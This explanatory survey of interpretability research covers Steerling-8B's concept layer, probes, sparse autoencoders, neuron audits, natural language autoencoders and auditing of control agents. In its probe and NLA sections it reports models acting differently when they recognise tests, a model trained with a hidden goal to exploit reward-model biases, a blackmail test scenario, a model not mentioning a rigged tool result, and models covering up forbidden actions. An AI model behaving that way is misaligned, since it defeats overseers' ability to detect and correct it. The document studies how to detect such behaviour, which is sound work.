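Fifty concepts may be enough to classify birds, but a language model needs more because it covers almost every subject. Guide Labs has built the largest test of the approach so far, an 8-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 labelled concepts.

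No suitable list of concepts existed, so they built one:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an existing language model tag each passage with its topic, purpose, tone and so on. This produced 14 million distinct tags.
2. Software sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by similarity of meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups.
3. The language model gave each remaining group a short name and a one-sentence description, and the team merged near-duplicates.
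4. They trained a smaller model to apply the finished list to about 11 billion passages.

The final list has 33,732 labels. The team wrote roughly 126 of them, covering topics such as tone and references to demographic groups, and a language model named nearly all the rest. The names are in plain English and were fixed before Steerling-8B was trained, but people did not choose most of them or apply them to the text. The concepts are therefore "human-labelled" in a weaker sense than the handwashing device's states, all of which its designers wrote.

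The labels are also noisy. An automatic judge rated how well the smaller model's labels fitted passages it hadn't seen, giving an average of 2.94 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2, meaning the concept is at least minimally present, as a success.

The researchers tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of words that are unusually common in passages with that label. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent, and named each one. In a second round on 34 concepts, people rated competing names without knowing where each came from.

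| Source of the name | Average fit to the word list (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The language model's label | 3.98 |
| Other annotators | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the same subject area | 2.08 |

So the machine-written names are at least as good as names people wrote from the same words. The comparison slightly favours the machine, which was given the original tags, while the annotators had only the word lists. More importantly, the study tested only whether a name fits a set of texts, not whether the number with that name inside Steerling-8B stands for the same thing.

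### How concepts add up to a word

Like other language models, Steerling-8B computes a vector h for each position in the text and gives every possible token a score based on it. Its concept layer sits just before that last step and splits the vector into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the vectors for the labelled concepts, which Guide Labs calls known concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 discovered concepts, which nobody gave a meaning before training. The third part, ε, is the residual channel, defined as what remains after the first two. At most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can be active at one position.

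The score of a token y is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the vector of weights for that token. Suppose the token is "nurse" and the concept "hospital care" is 0.9 active. If its vector adds 4 to the score of "nurse" at full activity, it contributes 3.6. Let the other known concepts add 1.4, the discovered concepts −4 and the residual 1. The score is then 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, and a user can see each concept's contribution to it.

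Training adds several losses so that these parts learn what they are meant to represent. One compares the known concepts with the labels. Because a label indicates only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, this loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once. If its activity is 0.5 on each of three words, that probability is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A second loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known concepts miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups.

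Early in training, the team often replaced the network's own concept activities with the true labels to limit leakage, much as independent training does. They phased this out later because a model in use has no true labels. The overlap between known and discovered concepts measured 1.55 at the end of that phase and rose to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions, so the two sets of concepts became less separate.

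An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual channel. It added up only the known and discovered concepts, so everything had to pass through one group or the other. Madsen and colleagues compared the two versions in a smaller model and kept the residual channel because performance was poor without it. Even a list of 134,000 concepts therefore left out information that affected performance.

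They measure how much each route carries by taking the absolute size of the three contributions to a score.

| Stage of training | Known and discovered concepts together | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| After further training on maths, code and steering | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| After training to follow instructions | 89.3% | 10.7% |

The 89% in the last row combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of each prediction the labelled concepts explain. The discovered concepts don't count as labelled in advance, because Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them afterwards from the words they promote. Some are easy to name, such as British spelling or typing errors. On a coherence score computed from the model's own vectors, the discovered concepts mostly fall between 0.20 and 0.30, compared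 with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known concepts.

Absolute sizes can also understate the residual's effect on the score. In the "nurse" example, the concepts account for 9 of the 10 units, but the known and discovered contributions largely cancel, so removing the residual would halve the score from 2 to 1.

### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Some were ordinary language models, which predict one token at a time, and others were diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens within a block in any order. Ten times more computing power lowered the loss in the ordinary models by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it, and in the diffusion models by about 11% without it and 15% with it.

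The layer's concept list has a fixed size, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter core, but 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore start at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow, and the layer doesn't itself make them learn faster. The results are good evidence that this disadvantage doesn't increase with scale over the range tested. They don't directly measure it at 8 billion parameters, because the model of that size was compared with other organisations' models instead of an otherwise identical model without the layer.

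| Model | Average of seven benchmarks, before instruction training | Average of six benchmarks, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of its rivals, which also include Gemma 7B (60.4). Madsen and colleagues describe this as within roughly 10%, and note that every rival used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, the gap is about 12 points, or a quarter of the rivals' average. This table can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effects of less computing power, different data or problems during training. For instance, Madsen and colleagues traced a decline in general knowledge to masking too much of the text, and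 more moderate masking helped to reverse it. The rivals are also small models from 2023 to 2025, far behind the best systems of 2026.

### Whether the labels cause the output

A critic argues in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* that training a layer to match labels could make a model look interpretable even when the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The same concern applies to any method that trains a model using the tool people use to inspect it, because the model may learn to produce the results the tool rewards while its behaviour depends on something else.

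Some of Guide Labs' evidence doesn't show whether the concepts affect what the model writes. *Steerling-8B*, the company's announcement of the model, reports that the known concepts can be detected in new text with a score of 96.2%, where guessing would score 50%. That shows the concepts' activities track the labels, but a separate classifier attached to an ordinary language model could do the same without affecting the model's output.

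The three parts add up to h for any set of concept vectors, even random ones, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The exact sum therefore doesn't show that the labels affect the model's predictions. If the layer wrongly scored "hospital care" at 0.1 instead of 0.9, ε would absorb the difference and the model would choose the same word. The labels have a causal role only to the extent that predictions change when someone alters a concept while holding the rest fixed, or removes ε.

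Guide Labs reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is evidence that the concept layer accounts for most of the model's performance on them. But the test left the discovered concepts in place, so it can't show that the labelled ones are responsible.

The steering experiments test the labelled concepts more directly. For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, the researchers added the concept's vector to the model's internal state while it wrote, to steer it towards that concept. An automatic judge rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read.

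| Method | Concept present (0–2) | Quality (0–2) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The third row is the most informative because, at that stage, nobody had trained the model to respond to steering. Adding a concept's vector was enough to make the model write about that concept, so the vectors must influence its output and not only label concepts. However, about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active at any strength.

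The team then trained the model to activate a concept when they injected its vector and to use words associated with that concept. This improved steering, but the better scores are weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily works, because the training rewarded exactly this response. Even after the training, steering did no better overall than describing the concept in the prompt.

An attempt to suppress a concept suggests that its vector can affect words unrelated to its label. When the researchers subtracted the effect of "academic and commercial publishing" from the word scores, publishing words became less likely, as intended, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this by subtracting only from the words that the concept promotes, but the concept's vector still lowers the scores of unrelated words whenever the model uses it.

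The critic's strong claim, that the labelled concepts might have no causal effect, is therefore hard to maintain. The critic can still make the weaker claim that a concept that steers the model when someone injects it may not have caused a particular sentence the model produced without injection. To test this, researchers could take ordinary sentences, switch off the labelled concepts with the largest reported contributions, hold the discovered concepts and the residual fixed, and count how often the model outputs a different word.

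## Reading a latent space after training

Guide Labs had to choose 33,732 concepts before it could train Steerling-8B, and any information the list omitted had to pass through unlabelled channels. Researchers can instead train a network without these restrictions and translate its vectors into terms people understand afterwards. The network then loses no performance to readability, and the method works on existing models. It may also reveal things that nobody would have put on a list. However, the translation may be wrong, because nothing in the training pushed the network to store information in a form people can read.

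Most research of this kind concerns language models. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The four main ways of reading activations differ in how much researchers must know beforehand about what they are looking for.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a formula that tests a vector for one property. The formulas that recovered the block's position from *LeWorldModel*'s 192 numbers were linear probes.

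To build one for the patient system, researchers need vectors from hours that a nurse marked as distressed and from hours marked as calm. The simplest method averages each group and takes the difference. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and average (0.9, 0.7) for distress and (0.1, 0.1) for calm. The difference is w = (0.8, 0.6), the same distress direction as in the earlier example, and a new vector z gets the score

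score = w · z

where the dot stands for the same multiplying and adding that recovered the distress level before. The vector (0.5, 1.0) again scores 1. The point halfway between the two averages scores 0.64, so the probe classes this patient as distressed.

Probes take very little compute to run and often work very well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used them to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, and *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect performance. Anthropic used a probe to look for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), the probe detected it in Claude Mythos Preview 8% to 17% of the time during safety tests.

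A good probe score shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the network uses it. The computer scientist David Bau treats these as separate questions in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. In the patient system, a probe might reliably detect from the vector that the television is on, even if the system would make the same decision about calling the carer with it off.

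To find out whether a direction matters, researchers have to change it and watch what the model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%, which showed that the direction affected behaviour. The 8% is a rough figure because subtracting a vector only partly removes the awareness and can disturb other things.

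A probe also depends on the examples used to train it. If every distressed patient in the nurse's records was shouting, the probe may miss quiet distress, which could lie along another direction. *God Help Us* adds that if engineers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects some concept, the model may store that concept elsewhere. Probes also can't find concepts that nobody thought to test for.

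### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find the features in a vector without using labels. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons (the individual numbers a layer computes) by packing unrelated features into overlapping directions. If so, a single neuron would respond to an arbitrary mixture of features, and researchers would have to recover the underlying directions before they could read the vector.

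An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each vector z as a sum:

ẑ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are directions learned from data, usually many more of them than there are numbers in z. Each f is the activity of one direction and can't be negative, and b is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term makes the sum match the original vector. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most of the activities to zero, so that only a few features describe any one vector. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and names it.

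The loss can favour the wrong features. The patient's vector (0.5, 1.0) came from distress of 1 along (0.8, 0.6) and movement of 0.5 along (−0.6, 0.8). If the SAE has also learned the direction (0, 1) for a visitor, then distress of 0.625 and a visitor activity of 0.625 add up to exactly the same vector. These activities total 1.25 instead of 1.5, so this combination has the lower loss, even though it understates the distress, omits the movement and includes a visitor who wasn't there.

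*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often SAEs miss the right features, using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Real activations may behave differently, but a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are right.

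SAEs also gave disappointing results on practical tasks. When Smith and colleagues tested them for detecting harmful intent, SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes. The researchers had expected SAE probes to cope better with new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. They reasoned that a probe using a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples than one using the whole vector. Features that seemed easy to interpret were often inactive in texts where they should have been active, and weak activity often had no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

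Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAE probes in conditions where they might have done better than other methods, such as when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. SAEs also looked promising for detecting spurious correlations and poor data sets, but the researchers got similar results without them.

Most of these tests used labelled data, and when labels exist there is little reason to expect an indirect method to beat a direct one. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs as detectors than against using them to discover things nobody had labelled. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs useful for discovery.

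### Reading neurons directly

Researchers may not need a second network if the superposition hypothesis is wrong, or much less important than they assumed. Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and helped propose superposition, argued this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-like shape they share. He argues that most other apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things as well. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

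Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and each side (or pole) may respond to different things, so the audits count poles. With the help of AI tools, the auditor looks at the texts in which a pole is active and judges whether one description covers them. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%.

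These figures depend on judgement. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one function or several depends on how much weak activity the auditor counts. An early tool assigned the same neuron unrelated functions because it used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says readers should treat the percentage as only a broad indication.

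| Network | Earlier finding | Cammarata's finding |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, last layer | Almost no neurons easy to interpret | 99–100% easy to interpret, after changes to the architecture |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons interpretable (2023) | About 70% of a sample of 500 have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | None given | About 90% of poles have one main job |

The GPT-2 XL result comes from *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a 2026 article in the Hindustan Times. With 500 neurons, chance could shift the figure by about four points either way, and a different definition of "interpretable" could shift it much more.

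Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from an image model, InceptionV1. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated things to share them, smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. He trained improved versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes and didn't find this pattern. In a small version, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in a larger one, separate neurons covered specific kinds. This is a real problem for the hypothesis, at least in image models, but the same test would be more informative in a language model, which has far more to represent.

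Other researchers have also found support for working with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, and use neurons to trace which parts of a model produce an output. A follow-up study by Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9% (summarised by the forum author testingthewaters, 2026, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

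All of this concerns neurons, whose values the network computes by applying a function to each number separately. That step would give different results if the space were rotated, which is some reason to expect individual neurons to have their own meanings. There is much less reason to expect this of the individual numbers in the vector that one layer passes to the next, and Cammarata's percentages don't cover that vector.

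Critics mostly accepted that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, but disputed how much can be concluded from that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the work solid but partly overstated, and pointed out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares figures from different models, measured by different standards.

An auditor who looks hard for one description that fits everything may also find one that is wrong. Cammarata found a neuron that was active on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali both produced more "pr" words. The unifying description seems right in that case, but a determined auditor can probably find something in common between almost any set of texts, so a description needs to predict where the neuron will be active in new ones. Goodfire's follow-up reports that automated descriptions do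 this to some extent.

According to the Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised the harder problem that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Each neuron would have a correct and harmless label. Testingthewaters adds that interpretability is supposed to explain behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts the auditors used. A neuron that does one thing in ordinary text may do another in the rare situations that people most want to understand.

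### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a whole activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a text t of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

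loss = ‖h − R(t)‖², with t ~ V(h)

so the text has to carry the information that R needs. The reconstructor learns from its error in the usual way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to good reconstructions.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a code that people can't read. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. Some early runs without the first step produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

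The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

For the fraction of variance explained, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. SAEs missed most of the true features while explaining a similar share of the variance, 71%, so the case for NLAs needs other evidence.

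### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Some of that evidence comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. In one conversation, they mentioned it even before the user brought up vodka, the only obvious clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the answers untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples. This is probably their most convincing case, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that people could check without an NLA.

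In another test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis of SAE features supported this, because a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still processing the problem.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Given a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", the model had apparently planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually ended on "mouse" or "house", but the intervention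 worked cleanly only about half the time.

That edit put the word "mouse" into the text, so it might simply have made the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a system instruction rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although neither word names a number. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

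To measure evaluation awareness, researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. In ordinary coding work, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) counted, so the lowest of the ten rates may be noise. But the rate rose when researchers added a direction for evaluation awareness and fell when they subtracted it, as expected if the descriptions track something real.

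The method also missed cases. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model's output mentioned being tested in more cases than the descriptions detected. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't mention testing. A low detection rate therefore doesn't show that a model is unaware of the test.

### An auditing contest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data described a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases while hiding the reason. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it found that the model was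 exploiting known biases of reward models.

Agents with an NLA could win without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it and found descriptions linking the chocolate to known reward-model biases. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual biases but not for the idea that connected them.

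When agents could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the fictional paper, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of strange behaviours the agents found. An NLA trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the reward models behind them.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fictional paper. A description that mentions the paper may partly reflect that knowledge instead of the activation. This matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know why the model wrote a particular answer, but hardly at all to one who wants to know what the model has learned.

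### False details in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, and more training didn't make them much rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Removing a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking single statements.

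People can do these checks only for statements about the input. Suppose an NLA on the patient system produced "a visitor has just left, and the patient is becoming distressed". The carer could use the door sensor to check whether a visitor had left. If the description also included the claim that the system regards the patient's cries as unimportant, there would be no record to compare that claim with, and the carer couldn't tell how often such claims are wrong from the error rate for statements about visitors.

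*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an opinion piece on a forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the verbaliser can produce a false account of the thinking that people want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points. A probe or an SAE does simple arithmetic on the activation, whereas the verbaliser is a full language model that may add inferences of its own. They recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these by other means.

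NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which parts to read, and may choose wrongly.

### Changed priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The two best-known industrial teams in this field used to aim for a complete account of how a network produces its behaviour. Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim first. Nanda and colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately a few features reconstructed activations, but learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. Since then they have preferred to work on tasks with a measurable result, such as suppressing evaluation awareness, and to use the simplest method that works. They don't rule out that the older programme could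 succeed with more time.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this standard favours whatever beats simple methods soonest, at the expense of understanding. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post made a similar point about science, saying that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Cammarata's essay, published ten months later, gives the critics some support. He argues that each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to understand, so a nearly complete map might be within reach, though he calls this highly speculative. The negative results on SAEs don't bear much on that hope, because it doesn't depend on SAEs.

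Anthropic announced its own change in December 2026. Its interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is growing demand for this work, since recent models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it did so. The team also worries that what models write will become a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

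Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect activations directly. NLAs are one such tool, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use them to check for evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits. They still say that telling real statements from invented ones is one of the main difficulties of using NLAs in practice.

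## Do named states make a system auditable?

Named states help most when auditors compare a system's record with what happened. A nurse can confirm or dispute a log entry that reads "asleep, bedroom, calm", but not one that reads "code 317" until somebody has worked out what the code stands for. Auditors also need to know whether the log is genuine, whether the description covers new situations, and whether it predicts what the system will do. A system can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others.

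Liu tested the six properties from *Auditability Is Not One Property* on small neural networks that control simulated machines.

| Property | What an auditor checks | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Nobody has altered the log, and rerunning the recorded actions gives the recorded results | Why the system acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | A compressed log decodes to exactly the original | What the system learned |
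| Rule coverage | Rules extracted from the log also apply in new episodes | Whether the rules are right |
| Behavioural agreement | Two systems choose the same action in new situations | Whether they work in the same way |
| Composition quality | A policy built from several systems' rules performs well | Whether it settles conflicts between rules in the best way |
| Value-model reliability | Estimates of future reward hold up on new data | Whether a policy built on those estimates will work |

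The last two properties matter mainly to someone who wants to merge several systems, so many audits could skip them. The list also lacks a test of whether the recorded state matches the world. Liu didn't need one because the simulators supply exact positions and speeds, but a system for real patients would need one.

### Shared labels and different behaviour

Liu trained eight networks on each of two standard control tasks. The networks for each task differed only in their random seeds. In CartPole, a network keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm up to a target height, choosing among three actions.

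Each network acts on continuous measurements, four in CartPole (such as the angle of the pole) and six in Acrobot. To describe all the networks in the same terms, Liu divided the range of each measurement into four fixed bins. This produces 4⁴ = 256 cells for CartPole and 4⁶ = 4,096 for Acrobot. Each cell works like a labelled state, because a person can look up which angles and speeds it covers.

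Software then extracted rules from each network's training log. It wrote a rule for a cell if the network had taken the same action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits. For example, if a network visited a cell 100 times and pushed left 80 times, the rule for that cell was "push left".

The logs passed every check. Each entry carried a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on. When Liu altered a single reward in a copy of a CartPole log, the checking software rejected it at the first step. Rerunning the recorded actions also reproduced all of the roughly 2.9 million steps that Liu checked. This shows that the logs match the simulations, but not why the networks acted as they did. An auditor of the patient system could use hashes but not reruns, because events in a patient's life can't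 be repeated like a simulation.

The rules were much less informative than the logs. Liu measured the overlap between two sets of rules as

overlap = rules in both sets / rules in either set

The average rule overlap across all 28 pairs of CartPole networks was 0.56. In one pair that Liu examined more closely, the networks shared 77 of about 133 rules, an overlap of 0.58, and never had conflicting rules for the same cell. Liu then compared their actions in 10,000 new situations, half from each network's own play. The networks chose the same action 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each had picked between the two actions at random.

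One reason is that the two networks ended up in different situations. Each pushed left about as often as right in its own play. But when tested on situations from the other's play, one network chose a single action 4,994 times out of 5,000, and the other chose a single action all 5,000 times. A network that always pushes one way will agree about half the time with one that pushes each way equally often.

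The cells are also coarse, so two networks can share a rule for a cell and still act differently at many of the exact angles and speeds inside it. In addition, the rules came from training logs, which include exploratory actions and the actions of earlier, less trained versions of each network, while the comparison used the finished networks.

The rules also left out much of what the networks did. On average, a CartPole network's rules covered 48% of its steps in new episodes and matched its action on 89% of those. When Liu tried forcing networks to obey their own rules during training, coverage rose to 76% but the match rate fell to 68%. An auditor who looked only at coverage would miss that drop.

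The two networks in the close comparison also differed in how well they did the task. One kept the pole up for the full 500 steps, while the other lasted about 131. Their different behaviour is therefore unsurprising, but an auditor couldn't have guessed it from their 77 shared rules, none of which conflicted.

### What the merged rules showed

Liu also merged the eight sets of rules for each task into a single policy, which follows the most confident rule for the current cell. In CartPole, the merged policy kept the pole up for 206 steps on average, compared with 331 for the average single network. A policy that averaged the networks' outputs reached the full 500. Liu argues that the averaged policy can't show which network's experience led to a decision or when two networks disagreed. That information helps an auditor, but the merged policy kept the pole up for less than half as long as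 the averaged one.

In Acrobot, all eight networks failed every test episode and scored −500, the minimum. The merged policy averaged −443. Choosing at random among the matching rules did much better, at −187, which suggests that the confidence values attached to the rules were misleading.

The cause was the log Liu had used to extract the rules. It recorded exploratory actions from training, whereas in the tests each network always took its top-ranked action. When Liu rebuilt the rules from top-ranked actions on the same grid, the merged policy scored −142, compared with −234 for random choice. Readable rules can therefore mislead an auditor because of how the data behind them was collected, even when every state has a clear meaning.

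A policy built on estimates of future reward did worse still in CartPole, lasting about nine steps. The estimates hardly varied between situations, so they were a poor basis for choosing an action. Liu treats this as a failure of these particular estimates, not of the general method.

### How far the result reaches

The study shows that rule overlap can fail as a guide to behaviour, but not how often this happens, because the 51.4% figure comes from one pair of networks on one task. Liu also didn't try other numbers of bins. A finer grid might have revealed the differences, though it would have needed far more data per rule. In Acrobot, the average overlap was only 0.10, and the pair Liu examined had conflicting rules in 77 of the 98 cells where both had one. Liu didn't measure how often those two networks agreed in new situations.

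More importantly, the networks acted on the exact measurements rather than the cells, and Liu added the labels afterwards. The labelled patient system computes its action from the labelled state, so two copies with the same tables and the same belief will always make the same decision. Liu's result is a good reason to distrust labels that describe a network from outside, but it has little bearing on labels that a system acts on. A concept bottleneck is an intermediate case, because leakage lets its predictions depend on more than the labels.

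### A clear label that is wrong

A system can act on a labelled state and still be wrong about the world. Suppose the patient gets out of bed at three in the morning, but the mattress mat has jammed and still registers his weight. Table A gives "weight on the mat" a probability of 0.95 if he is asleep and 0.02 if he is moving around. If the system thought these two states were equally likely before the reading, its new belief that he is asleep is

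0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98

A jammed mat registers weight whatever the patient does, so the reading should have left the belief at 0.5. A second reading from the same mat raises the belief to more than 0.999 if the system assumes that the patient is unlikely to have got up between readings.

The log now records "asleep, bedroom, calm" with near certainty. The arithmetic is correct, so an auditor who repeats the calculation from the tables and the recorded readings will get the same answer. The fault is in the sensor model, which assumes a working mat. To find it, the auditor needs other evidence, such as a hall sensor activation at 3.05 or a nurse's account of seeing an empty bed.

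The label makes it easy to compare the system's recorded state with what happened, because anyone who saw the empty bed knows that "asleep, bedroom" was wrong. If the system had stored a latent vector instead, the auditor would first have needed a probe for sleep. A wrong answer from the probe could mean either that the system had misjudged the patient or that the probe had misread the vector.

### When a language model explains the agent

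An operator may never look at the state. Some developers attach a language model that describes in plain English what an agent believes and why it acted. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tests whether such descriptions can be trusted even when the agent's own state is readable.

Their agent tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation by up to 5 megawatts at a time. Its state consists of three labelled but continuous quantities: the level of demand, its trend and its volatility. The agent's belief about each quantity consists of a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty. At every step, a language model receives the old and new beliefs, the latest reading, the forecast and the action, and writes one sentence explaining the action. The researchers tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and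 Gemini.

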